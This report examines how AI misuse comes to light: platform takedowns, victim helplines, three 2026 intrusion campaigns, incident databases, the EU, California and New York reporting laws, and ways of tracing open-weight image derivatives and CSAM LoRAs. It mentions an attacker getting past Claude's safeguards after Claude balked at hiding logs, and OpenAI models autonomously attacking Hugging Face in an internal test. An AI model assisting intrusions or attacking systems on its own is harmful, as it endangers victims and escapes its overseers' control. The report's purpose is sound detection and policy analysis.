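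Britain is putting more emphasis on stopping illegal intimate images and deepfakes before they spread. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against their spread.

### Posts made with open-weight models

A platform can remove a post without knowing which model made it. The 48-hour rule applies equally to a deepfake from Grok and one from a model running on someone's laptop. Platforms can also suspend a group of accounts because they post the same text or share sign-up details, which apparently happened to accounts in the Takaichi campaign.

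Removing content is much easier than stopping the person who made it from making more. When Meta removed pages posing as African news outlets, OpenAI could close the ChatGPT account used to write for them. If the writer had used a downloaded model, the developer would have had no account to close.

An inference host can match a removed post to its logs if it keeps logs and someone sends it the post. But a platform will rarely know which host to ask. A comment generated with Qwen could have come from Alibaba's own service, from any of the other companies that host the model, or from a private computer. The platform would have to send the text to every likely host, and even if none of them found a match, someone could have run the model locally.

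Platforms also cannot remove content they don't know about. For example, a fake nude that classmates share in an encrypted chat may never reach a moderator unless one of them reports it.

For content from downloaded models, it may therefore be more useful for platforms to share leads with one another than with the developer. If the Chinese operator's reports were accurate, one unit was posting on more than 200 Western platforms, and a suspension on X would not have affected its accounts on the others.

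## Incident reports from victims, researchers and regulators

Victims can report misuse without access to a developer's logs or a platform's moderation tools. A girl may ask for help after a fake nude of her is shared in an encrypted class chat, and a company may notice that its data has been stolen even if the thief planned the attack with a model on a private computer. But victims seldom know which model someone used, or whether the person used one at all, so many of their reports never reach a developer.

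### How a report travels

If the girl lives in Britain, she can contact Report Remove, a confidential helpline for under-18s that IWF runs with the counselling service Childline, and say whether she thinks someone faked the picture. IWF's analysts decide whether it meets the legal definition of CSAM. If it does, they work to have it removed and can help block further sharing, while a Childline counsellor supports her. The developer of the model inside the app will probably never hear about the picture, because nobody needs to know which app made it to handle the report, and the classmate who made it is unlikely to say.

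A company whose data is stolen would report the theft to a data protection regulator. Its records may show the commands the attacker ran, but not the prompts that produced them. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), commands run by an AI agent look enough like a skilled person's work to get past victims' current defences.

| Where the report appears | Who usually supplies it | What it says about the model | When the developer hears |
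|---|---|---|---|
| Victim helpline | The victim | At most, that the victim suspects a fake | Usually never |
| Data protection regulator | The hacked organisation | Usually nothing | Usually never |
| Security researcher's report | The researcher | Sometimes the name, with prompts or files as evidence | Before publication, if the researcher gets in touch |
| Public incident database | Journalists and volunteers | The name, if a news story gives it | When someone at the company reads the story |

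The developer also needs someone to handle the reports it receives. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, published OpenAI's description of its formal response plans, which include thresholds for escalating an incident and staff on call. The institute found no information about a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

### Three campaigns that outsiders found

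Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took personal data, including 195 million tax records. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the intrusion while testing new ways to observe hackers online. Gambit found publicly accessible evidence that included long conversations between the attacker and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

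Check Point reports that the recovered record contained 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Claude objected early on, replying that "specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags." The attacker eventually got past its safeguards, though Claude still refused some later requests.

Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This suggests that Gambit's report prompted the investigation, but Anthropic may already have flagged some of the traffic.

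OpenAI also banned accounts belonging to the attacker and thanked Gambit for getting in touch. It said its tools had refused the attempts it identified. But Gambit said ChatGPT had advised the attacker on how to move through the agencies' networks, and Check Point described a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse data from the hacked servers. These accounts could all be true if OpenAI identified only some of the requests. It may have missed others because analysing server data can look like normal IT work.

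Amazon's security researchers found a second campaign, in which a Russian-speaking attacker or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that the attacker had left AI-generated attack plans, victims' settings and source code on a publicly accessible server. Amazon concluded that the attacker had used language models from at least two companies but did not name them. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* identifies them as Claude and DeepSeek. The server contained folders named "claude" and "claude-0", which held saved prompts and the results of tasks.

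Amazon says it shared its findings with "relevant partners" but doesn't say whether these included the AI companies. If not, the companies would have had to learn about the misuse from the news.

The third case involved Bissa Scanner, a system for breaking into websites in bulk. Researchers who found an exposed server counted more than 900 confirmed break-ins. The operator used Claude to understand and fix the scanner's code and to decide which victims were most valuable. Check Point says the researchers documented no attempt to get around Claude's safeguards, perhaps because much of the work looked like ordinary programming.

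| Campaign | First known activity | Outsiders' report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government | Late December 2025 | 24 February 2026 | About two months |
| FortiGate firewalls | 11 January 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 40 days |
| Bissa Scanner | September 2025 | April 2026 | About seven months |

The dates of the first two reports come from Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* and Field Effect's *Low‑skill threat actor leverages AI in FortiGate intrusion activity* (2026). The researchers may have told the developers before publishing, so the developers' delays could be shorter than these dates imply.

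In all three cases, the attackers had exposed their own files. Every operation in Check Point's digest came to light through an attacker's mistake or an AI company's monitoring, not through the victims' defences. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers. A careful attacker with a private model might do the same damage without anyone realising that AI was involved.

### Evidence that identifies the model

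A saved conversation is the most useful evidence because the developer can search its logs for the same text and find the account, as long as the logs still exist. If Gambit first contacted OpenAI around the time it published, OpenAI could already have deleted its API logs from the first month of the Mexican campaign, since it keeps them for 30 days.

Finding the account doesn't always identify the attacker. Bissa's operator collected other people's API keys for several AI services, and Check Point thinks criminals probably intended to use them to make their activity look like the key owners' activity.

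A settings file or a folder named after a model is weaker evidence than a conversation with the model. It suggests that the attacker had the software, but may not show which steps of the attack it helped with. Code style is even weaker evidence. Amazon noticed comments that repeated function names, which is common in AI-written code, but many models and some beginners write this way.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had to rely partly on indirect clues that the attackers had used AI in two campaigns in Latin America. In one, the attackers tried to install nine numbered versions of the same tool within two hours. Their server also held attack scripts that look like a model's successive attempts at a task, with names such as "exploit_creative" and "exploit_careful". In the other campaign, Unit 42 found NextChat, a free chat interface for language models,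 on the attackers' server.

It is reasonable to think the attackers used AI in both campaigns, particularly where the chat interface NextChat was found, but people also number their scripts and fix them by trial and error. NextChat works with many models, so its presence doesn't show whose model the attackers used. A developer that read the report could search its logs for the same file names, but finding none would not rule out its model.

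### Public incident databases

Two public databases collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors group reports about the same event into one numbered incident and record who allegedly developed the system, who used it and who suffered harm. The AI incidents monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies more on software, which finds, groups and classifies news stories.

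OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), the monitor's entry on the Mexican intrusion, includes an AI-generated explanation of its classification. The explanation classifies the event as an incident because harm had already happened, rather than as a hazard, which could cause harm. It notes that authorities had denied the breach but gives more weight to the news report and expert analysis. That reading of the coverage is sensible, but the entry adds no new evidence that the breach occurred or that Claude was involved.

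The entry is dated 25 February, when the news coverage appeared, but the attack began in December. A chart of attacks by month that used such dates would put this one in February.

Incident databases mostly collect published stories, so a developer will rarely first learn about misuse of its own model from them. They are more useful for learning from other companies' incidents. For example, if several entries describe criminals using a competitor's coding agent to sort stolen passwords, a developer can check whether anyone is using its own agent for the same thing.

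### Why the number of reports can mislead

A database built from news stories measures journalists' interest as well as harm. Suppose criminals use AI in 1,000 scams a month and newspapers cover ten of them. If editors become more interested and cover 20, the database will show twice as many incidents even though the number of scams hasn't changed. Newspapers are also more likely to cover the theft of 195 million tax records than a pensioner's loss of £400. Misuse of the best-known closed models is probably overrepresented too, because reporters are more likely to recognise the name Claude or ChatGPT than the name of an obscure derivative model.

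Many victims don't report harm. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC says that children who contact Childline about fake sexual images are often frightened and ashamed, and others are presumably too ashamed to call. Organisations may also have reasons to stay quiet, or may not know that anyone broke in. Gambit had named Mexico's electoral institute and the state of Jalisco as victims, but the institute told reporters that it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems.

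Duplicate entries inflate the count of campaigns. Unit 42 calls one Latin American campaign CL-CRI-1131, while another security company, CloudSEK, calls it Operation Escaneo, so someone counting names would count it twice.

Descriptions of the same attack can also differ enough to confuse software. Early coverage of the Mexican intrusion said it lasted about a month, while later accounts said about two months or more. Check Point attributed it to one operator, but Live Science described a small group.

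### Rising harm, unknown models

Official counts of harm avoid some of the problems of press coverage, but they contain even less information about models. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. A developer would see nothing if the attackers ran an open model themselves, and might see only the reseller's account if they bought access.

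Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than seven a day). AI is the suspected cause of many of these breaches, and the sudden rise fits automated attacks well.

However, one attack can lead to many breach reports. If someone breaks into a company that stores data for 300 shops, each shop might have to file its own report. A newly discovered flaw in popular software could also cause a sudden increase in reports, whether or not the attackers used AI. To find out how many of the 830 breaches involved a particular model, investigators would need evidence from the attackers' side, such as prompts, and most victims don't have it.

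The figures are still a good reason for a developer to look more closely at traffic aimed at Japanese organisations, although they do not include a phrase, file or account to search for.

The same difficulty affects Report Remove's figures. In the first half of 2026, young people made 420 reports that included at least one picture they believed was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The monthly average rose from 33 to 70.

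The helpline only began asking in 2025 whether pictures were fake, so some of the rise might reflect greater familiarity with the question. "Faked" also covers any editing, whether with AI tools or ordinary photo software, much as the checkbox on NCMEC's form covered several kinds of AI-related report.

IWF analysts judged that 268 of the reports from 2026 contained pictures that met the legal definition of CSAM, up from 221 in the whole of 2025. Their assessment doesn't confirm that AI made the pictures, and a child who correctly reports a picture as fake may not know which app someone used to make it.

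### What developers must report by law

Laws on AI incidents mainly require developers to report what they know to governments. These laws can give developers a reason to look for misuse and let officials compare incidents at several companies, but they can't alert a developer to misuse it has missed.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk", to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for developers that sign it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text of California's law. New York's RAISE Act uses definitions very similar to California's but takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

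| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | Catastrophic harm, death or injury after theft of the weights or loss of control, or dangerous deception of the developer by the model | Nearly the same as in California |
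| Deadline | Under the code, 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Does a user's misuse count? | Yes, if the harm is serious enough | Only in extreme cases | Only in extreme cases |

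The EU definition covers incidents to which an AI system contributed indirectly, so it can include many serious crimes. It would not include a single fraudulent message or a student cheating in an exam. Under the code, developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. If someone used a model against a European tax authority as the attacker did in Mexico, the developer would probably have to report it within five days of learning about its model's role.

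California's threshold is far higher. Misuse counts mainly if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or another listed crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

The Mexican intrusion would probably not have qualified as a critical safety incident under SB 53, even if the damage had exceeded $1 billion, because a person directed it with more than 1,000 prompts. The law also requires developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations, because they did not count as a critical safety incident.

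A case that did not involve misuse shows how high the threshold is for reporting an incident under SB 53. On 16 July 2026, the model hub Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test, as Arnold and Llerena explain in Lawfare. A state official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an SB 53 report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The head of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

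New York's shorter deadline will make less difference if outsiders have to discover the misuse. Suppose a cyberattack begins on 1 March 2027, a researcher tells the developer on 1 May, and the case is serious enough for all three laws. The developer would have to report to New York by 4 May, to the EU by 6 May and to California by 16 May. New York's deadline would fall 12 days before California's, but still more than two months after the attack began.

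The penalties could encourage companies to take New York's reporting deadline seriously. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the duty to report starts only once the developer knows enough about an incident, so the law does not directly punish a company for failing to notice misuse.

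Members of the public can also submit confidential reports to California through a portal provided by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, but the state has no duty to review reports from the public. SB 53 lets officials share incident reports with lawmakers and other parts of government, but does not mention sharing them with other AI companies. If one developer bans criminals and they move to another, the first developer's report to the state may therefore not warn the second.

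A victim who knows which model someone used may do better to contact the developer directly. SB 53 helps a little, because when a developer it covers releases a new model, the developer must also publish a way for people to contact it.

California's first annual summary of incidents is due in January 2027. It must combine and anonymise the incidents, so it may not show which models were involved. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Illinois has also passed a law on incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

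California's rules may become stricter. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies in September to develop safety regulations. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight.

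### Misuse that no log records

When someone misuses a downloaded model on their own computer, an outside report may be the only sign the developer gets. The victim can describe the harm without knowing anything about the model, and a researcher may find the attacker's records.

In one campaign that Unit 42 analysed, the attacker's AI agent accidentally exposed everything in its home directory, including its session logs, by starting a file server there. The logs showed that the agent had mainly used DeepSeek for the attack. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also runs them for customers, so the model may have run on DeepSeek's servers or elsewhere. If it ran on the attacker's own machine, DeepSeek would have no copy of the conversations, and the exposed logs might be the only record.

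By then, the attack has already happened, and the developer can't disable the attacker's copy. It can still tell inference hosts what to look for, warn likely targets and test its next model against the same kind of request. A report can also help the girl in the class chat by getting the picture taken down, even if the model that made it ran offline.

The reporting laws also depend on outsiders in these cases. The EU's duties cover the most capable open-weight models, and SB 53 covers open-weight models trained with enough computing power. But a developer with no logs usually can't report an incident until someone tells it that one has happened.

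## Tracing open-weight models through hubs, hosts and malware

The developer of a downloaded model can look for traces of misuse without waiting for a victim to complain. People who modify open-weight models often publish the results, companies rent them out, and criminals leave copies of their tools behind, so some traces are publicly searchable. Most show that someone has prepared or installed a model, but very few show what a particular person did with it.

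### What a model hub records

Someone can train a LoRA, a small add-on file, to make a public image generator draw a particular actress. If they share it on a hub such as Civitai, its page will usually list its name, the model it works with, a description, sample pictures, the words that activate it and the number of downloads. The image generator's developer can read all of this, like any other visitor.

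The declared parent model is the most useful item for the developer because it lets them search for derivatives. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 image models from eight hubs, all advertised for purposes that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. About 92% listed their parent model. Of these, 4,812 listed an early version of Stable Diffusion, so a simple search would have found them.

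The prohibited purposes range from serious abuse to fan art. About three quarters of the models were for sexual content and 38% were for copying characters or other intellectual property, with some overlap. The models also included 935 that imitated real people and 1,105 that involved minors in sexual contexts. The total counts every version and every copy on another hub separately, so the number of distinct models is lower.

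Wang and colleagues call their total a lower bound because a keyword search misses models that hide their purpose. But their classifier also made errors that inflate the total. Experts checked a sample of 500 models and found that about 12% of the harmful purposes it had assigned were wrong.

Other items on a model's page are less dependable. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 63,288 LoRAs from one large hub. Only 21% contained detailed training records, mainly because training programs vary in how much information they save. Mai and colleagues warn that uploaders supply many of these signals themselves and can easily falsify them, and that the signals disappear when a model moves to a private forum or messaging channel.

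Download counts are a poor measure of misuse, because one person may download a model and never open it while another makes 10,000 images from a single download. Some developers ask for contact details before a download, which tells them who has the model but not what those people do with it.

Investigators can learn more from hub data when they compare pages. Wang and colleagues linked models whose pages shared outside links, much as an AI company links accounts that share a payment card. The largest group had 668 models on three hubs. Two documents connected nearly all of them, an order form with prices for custom models and a list of 914 completed orders. A moderator checking one page at a time could easily have missed that this was a business.

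A request for a model can be an even earlier signal. Civitai users can post "bounties" asking others to make something, and some ask for the likeness of a real person. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a Civitai notice on some of these pages that permits only non-sexual images and explains how the person can have the bounty removed. A bounty may name the target before the model exists, so a hub that acts on it could prevent the harm.

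### Nearly 35,000 models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" to measure how many derivatives imitate real people. It found 34,439, which had been downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four fifths were LoRAs. Some of the people imitated were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

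The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux, another family of open image models. They identified about 2,080 that imitated real people, and 96% of these targeted women. Civitai hosted nearly 1,900 of them and Hugging Face about 200.

Mai and colleagues describe the larger set as 35,000 variants capable of generating non-consensual images. That is probably true of most of them, but Hawkins and colleagues did not test the variants. They generated no images, for ethical reasons, and relied on what uploaders had written. Someone could also use a LoRA of an actor to make an ordinary portrait.

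Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "nude", while 14.5% had the tag "sexy". The rarity of the "nude" tag is weak evidence of innocent intentions, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a good reason to avoid the word.

Banning the busiest uploaders would have removed only part of the collection. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, or about 3%, but half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one each. Deleted models are also easy to replace, since many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes.

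### Removed from one hub, copied to another

Civitai first stopped people from earning money from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May 2025 it banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company partly attributed the ban to new laws in the United States and Europe and was also under pressure from payment processors. Tensor.Art, another hub, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

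Civitai could already find these models without a better detector, because uploaders had been labelling them "Celebrity" for two and a half years. It acted when the consequences of leaving them up became worse for the company.

Users had started organising copies before the ban took effect. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that they uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues, whose data runs to May 2026, found 997 models that Civitai had removed but people could still reach through an archive site. These were 12% of the 8,318 models they found through that site, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that they were 12% of all 23,947.

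The archive stores many of its files on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to 942 collections there, and four fifths of them had an empty description or none. Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, but visitors are unlikely to report a file if they can't tell what it does. However, just 424 accounts had uploaded all of these files, and a small team could review that many accounts.

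Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share hashes of the models they remove. Exact hashes would find only unchanged copies, but there seem to be many of those, because two of the collections contained the same 9,982 file names.

Four uploaders added a long, meaningless string of politically sensitive Chinese phrases to their descriptions, partly so they could find unauthorised copies of their work with an ordinary web search. A developer could do the same with any distinctive text that people tend to copy along with its model.

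### Screening a LoRA without making an image

A hub would normally find out what an unlabelled LoRA does by generating pictures with it. If the hub suspects the LoRA makes CSAM, this test could itself be a crime. Mai and colleagues report that England and Wales have passed a law allowing approved organisations to test models for this purpose, though the scheme was not yet running. The United States has no such exemption.

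Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, propose a method called Gaussian probing that produces no picture. It works as follows:

1. The hub loads the LoRA into the image generator it modifies.
2. It gives the generator random noise, the normal starting point for a picture, and no prompt.
3. The generator runs through its usual steps for turning noise into a picture, while software records the activations in some of its inner layers. The software never converts the result into an image.
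4. The hub repeats this with new noise and averages the recordings.
5. A classifier, trained on LoRAs whose purpose is already known, judges the average.

If *h*₁ is the recording from the first sample of noise, averaged over all the steps, and there are *m* samples, the classifier receives

Φ = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₘ) / *m*

One sample of noise might lead towards a landscape and another towards a face. Averaging over many samples reduces these differences and leaves mostly the LoRA's general effect on the generator.

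The researchers tested the method on LoRAs that offenders had made to produce CSAM, which they accessed through authorised organisations: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for its successor SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. The classifier caught all of them. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary LoRAs for the first two generators and 4.21% for FLUX.1-dev, where the team used four samples of noise per file instead of 512. It also flagged a few per cent of LoRAs for adult pornography. Some of those flags may be correct, since an uploader could have included abuse images in the training data without saying so.

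These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. A method that missed 15% of CSAM LoRAs would still catch all 18 in a test about one time in twenty. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they are not claiming near-perfect detection in real use.

False alarms would also be a problem on a busy hub. Suppose people upload 100,000 LoRAs in a month and 50 of them are for CSAM. A detector that caught all 50 but had a false-positive rate of 1% would also flag about 1,000 harmless files, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct. With a false-positive rate of 4.21%, about 1% would be correct. Reviewers could not check a flagged LoRA by generating a picture, so they would have to look at the description, the sample images and the uploader's other files, or pass the LoRA to an organisation with permission to test it.

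Africa and colleagues propose a cheaper method that reads the file without running the generator. A LoRA stores two small tables of numbers, *B* and *A*, for each layer it modifies, and the change to that layer's weights is their product, Δ*W* = *BA*. In a simplified case, the change has the form

Δ*W* = γ *w* *a*ᵀ

where *a* is the cue that activates the LoRA, *w* is what the LoRA then adds to the picture, and γ is its strength. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, recovers the direction of *w*. The method collects this direction from many layers and gives the results to a simple classifier. Changing the activating word or the LoRA's strength should make little difference, because the method looks at *w* rather than *a* or γ.

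For legal and ethical reasons, the team tested this only on harmless LoRAs, on subjects ranging from birds to textures. It trained some on faces of children, young people and adults. The method told these three groups apart with an AUROC of 0.993, meaning it scored a LoRA from a given age group higher than one from another group about 99% of the time. Gaussian probing scored 0.967 on the same task. When the team hid the subject behind a secret trigger word, the score for LoRAs of children was still 0.96.

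| | Gaussian probing | Reading the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Running the image generator with the LoRA | Only the LoRA file |
| Test on real CSAM LoRAs | Caught all 126 | None |
| False alarms | Up to 4.21% of ordinary LoRAs | No confident errors on 627 harmless LoRAs of other subjects, such as birds |
| Main uncertainty | Few CSAM files to test on | Whether it can recognise abuse as well as age |

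The last row matters most for the second method. A LoRA that a parent trained on family photos would also register as a LoRA of a child. A hub would have to combine the age score with a test for sexual content, a combination Africa and colleagues did not test. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade their detector and withheld the details.

Both methods need a separately trained classifier for each image generator, and both can miss harm that arises only when a user combines several files. Their advantage is that they don't depend on what the uploader wrote, so the police could use the second method on a file with no description, such as one from a seized computer.

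### Linking a derivative to its parent

A developer that finds a harmful model may need to know whether it descends from its own. Declared parents answer this only when the uploader is honest. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to check:

- A developer can train a fingerprint into a model before release, such as a fixed reply to a secret question. If a suspicious model gives the same reply, it is probably a derivative.
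- Researchers can compare the weights of many models and reconstruct a family tree, with no preparation by the developer.
- Statistical tests can estimate whether two models came from independent training runs.

The second and third methods work because further training usually changes a model's weights only a little, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. They are harder to apply to a LoRA, which does not contain the parent's weights. The layout of a LoRA file can show which type of generator it fits, but LoRAs for Pony and Illustrious could have the same layout because both models are derivatives of SDXL.

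Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat fingerprints and family trees with some effort, but both make anonymous misuse harder. Before accusing anyone of breaking its licence, a developer would need to know how often a test wrongly links unrelated models. Even if the link is certain, it identifies only the parent model and does not show who made the derivative or whether anyone has used it.

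### Inference hosts and public code

Wang and colleagues found that two inference hosts offered 3,930 of the models they studied, so customers could use those models without downloading them. Each host could count the requests for each model, see which accounts sent them and read the prompts if it kept them. Neither host publishes usage figures, so researchers don't know how often people use these models.

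The model's name alone should have led to some checks. A host can spot the risk in a model advertised for sexual images of real people before anyone uses it, whereas with a general model it would have to wait for a suspicious prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that hosts screen models before offering them, record where each came from and filter the generated images.

Hubs can also act as hosts. Hugging Face, for example, lets people publish small apps that run models on its site. In July 2026, the campaign group AI Forensics tried nine of the site's most popular image-editing tools, and seven undressed a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must cover many more tools than these nine. France's commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission,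 the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA capables de créer*). Any developer or host could repeat the test every week, since it only involves typing an ordinary request and looking at the result.

Public code also contains traces, because programmers name the models their software uses. Wang and colleagues searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found 1,102 projects that referred to models in their collection. Most were general tools, but 15 were designed for harmful services. One was a sexual role-play chatbot that combined an image model with a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 whose safeguards had been removed. Its characters included a girl described as 17. Alibaba could have found this project by searching for the names of modified versions of Qwen, although the code does not show how many people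 ran it.

### Exposed servers and malware

People sometimes run a model on their own server and accidentally leave it open to the internet. Programs that serve models commonly list the installed models for anyone who connects, so researchers can scan for such servers and record what is on them. Unlike download counts, these scans can show where people have installed a particular derivative, but they don't show why. Most owners are probably companies or hobbyists who forgot to set a password, and any misuse may come from a stranger who found the server.

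Malware can contain much more specific evidence. In 2025, Google reported malware that called a hosted Qwen model. To do this, a program needs to know which model to ask for, where to send the request and what to ask, and it will usually need an access key as well. An analyst who obtains a copy of the program may be able to recover all of these:

| What the malware contains | Who can use it | What it can lead to |
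|---|---|---|
| The model's name | The developer | A test of how the model responds to such requests |
| The host's address | Investigators | The company that may hold the logs |
| An access key | The host | The account, and other requests made with the same key |
| The prompts | The host and other security companies | Matching requests in logs, and related malware |

The key is the best lead, but it may belong to someone whose account the attacker broke into. Cancelling it would still cut that copy of the malware off from its model. If the malware ran a small model on the victim's computer instead, there would be no key to cancel and no host with logs, though the attacker would have to deliver a much larger file.

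The 2026 attacks in the previous section left similar evidence on the attackers' servers, including saved prompts and session logs with DeepSeek's name in them. In both cases, investigators had to find the tools first. An exposed server or a malware sample shows what one attacker used, but not how many others use the same model more carefully.

### What open-weight developers should monitor

Tse and colleagues' framework calls monitoring after an open-weight release "methodologically underdeveloped". It suggests that developers:

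- study the abuse that companies see on comparable closed models, to work out how people may be misusing the downloaded one
- monitor derivatives on public hubs
- take part in shared systems for early warnings and responding to incidents
- collect reports through whatever feedback channels they have

The framework recommends matching the amount of monitoring to the model's capability, with continuous monitoring for an open-weight model more capable than the best closed ones and lighter measures for a model well below them. Under the framework, hubs and hosts would take over checking who their customers are and how they use the model.

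According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's code of practice has developers of the most capable open models evaluate them, test them against attacks, protect them from cyberattacks, and track and report serious incidents. Someone who modifies a model can also become responsible for it if the changes significantly affect its abilities or risks. A LoRA that adds one person's face probably wouldn't change a model that much.

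There is little evidence that developers do this monitoring. The framework names no company that follows its advice for the period after release, and it cites Meta's own safety framework as acknowledging the gap. Its main example from a developer, Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3, took place before the weights were public. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful purposes before releasing it, to see how dangerous a modified version could become. Such a test is useful for forecasting misuse but can't detect it, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported one.

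According to Hawkins and colleagues, the model hub Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to generate CSAM and was removing about five to ten models a month. Suriyakumar and colleagues say Civitai still depends on users and outsiders to report harmful models. Both could be true if its upload checks mainly catch files with revealing names or descriptions.

A developer could start with much less than the framework involves. One employee could search the main hubs each week for new derivatives of the company's model, sort them by downloads, and report any advertised for illegal uses. These searches would miss every private model, but they would have found most of the "Celebrity" models long before Civitai banned them.

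### What openness lets outsiders find

Supporters of open weights argue that many other people can examine the model, which helps make up for the developer's loss of visibility. According to Tse and colleagues, outside researchers can check a developer's claims, test the model with the same tools that attackers would use, and find biases and security flaws sooner. They add that defenders can run the model on their own computers and adapt it to their needs.

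The studies of hubs support part of this argument. Hawkins and colleagues counted tens of thousands of models of real people without asking any developer for data, and other researchers could repeat their search. Nobody outside OpenAI could search ChatGPT's logs this way. The public learns about misuse of closed models mostly from reports that the companies choose to publish.

But finding a flaw in a model does not reveal who is misusing it. Researchers who study a downloaded model can show that its safeguards are easy to remove, but they cannot see what other people type into their private copies. The benefit also depends on someone acting on the findings, and Tse and colleagues note that downstream developers may not adopt a fix.

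Openness therefore helps most with misuse that people advertise. Outsiders documented the deepfake models on Civitai, and payment processors were largely responsible for getting them removed.

### Misuse that leaves no trace until late

Private use of a downloaded model leaves none of these traces. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some people are learning to make sexual deepfakes themselves as the legal consequences of sharing them grow. If they run the model on their own computers and don't share the images, hubs can see at most a download of a popular general model, among millions of innocent downloads.

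Misusing a model to write text or code takes even less preparation than making deepfakes. A fraudster can write scam messages with an ordinary language model and no special add-on, so there is no suspicious derivative to find. The first outside trace is the message that reaches a victim, and it may not reveal the model. Someone who writes malware with a local model may leave no trace until the malware runs on another person's computer. If the finished program doesn't call a model, an analyst may find no sign of AI in it.

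Biology could be the most dangerous case, because the first visible sign might be an outbreak. A person could ask a local model about a pathogen for months without publishing a model, sending a message or attacking a computer. But they would need physical materials to make anything from the answers, and many projects would involve ordering DNA from a manufacturer.

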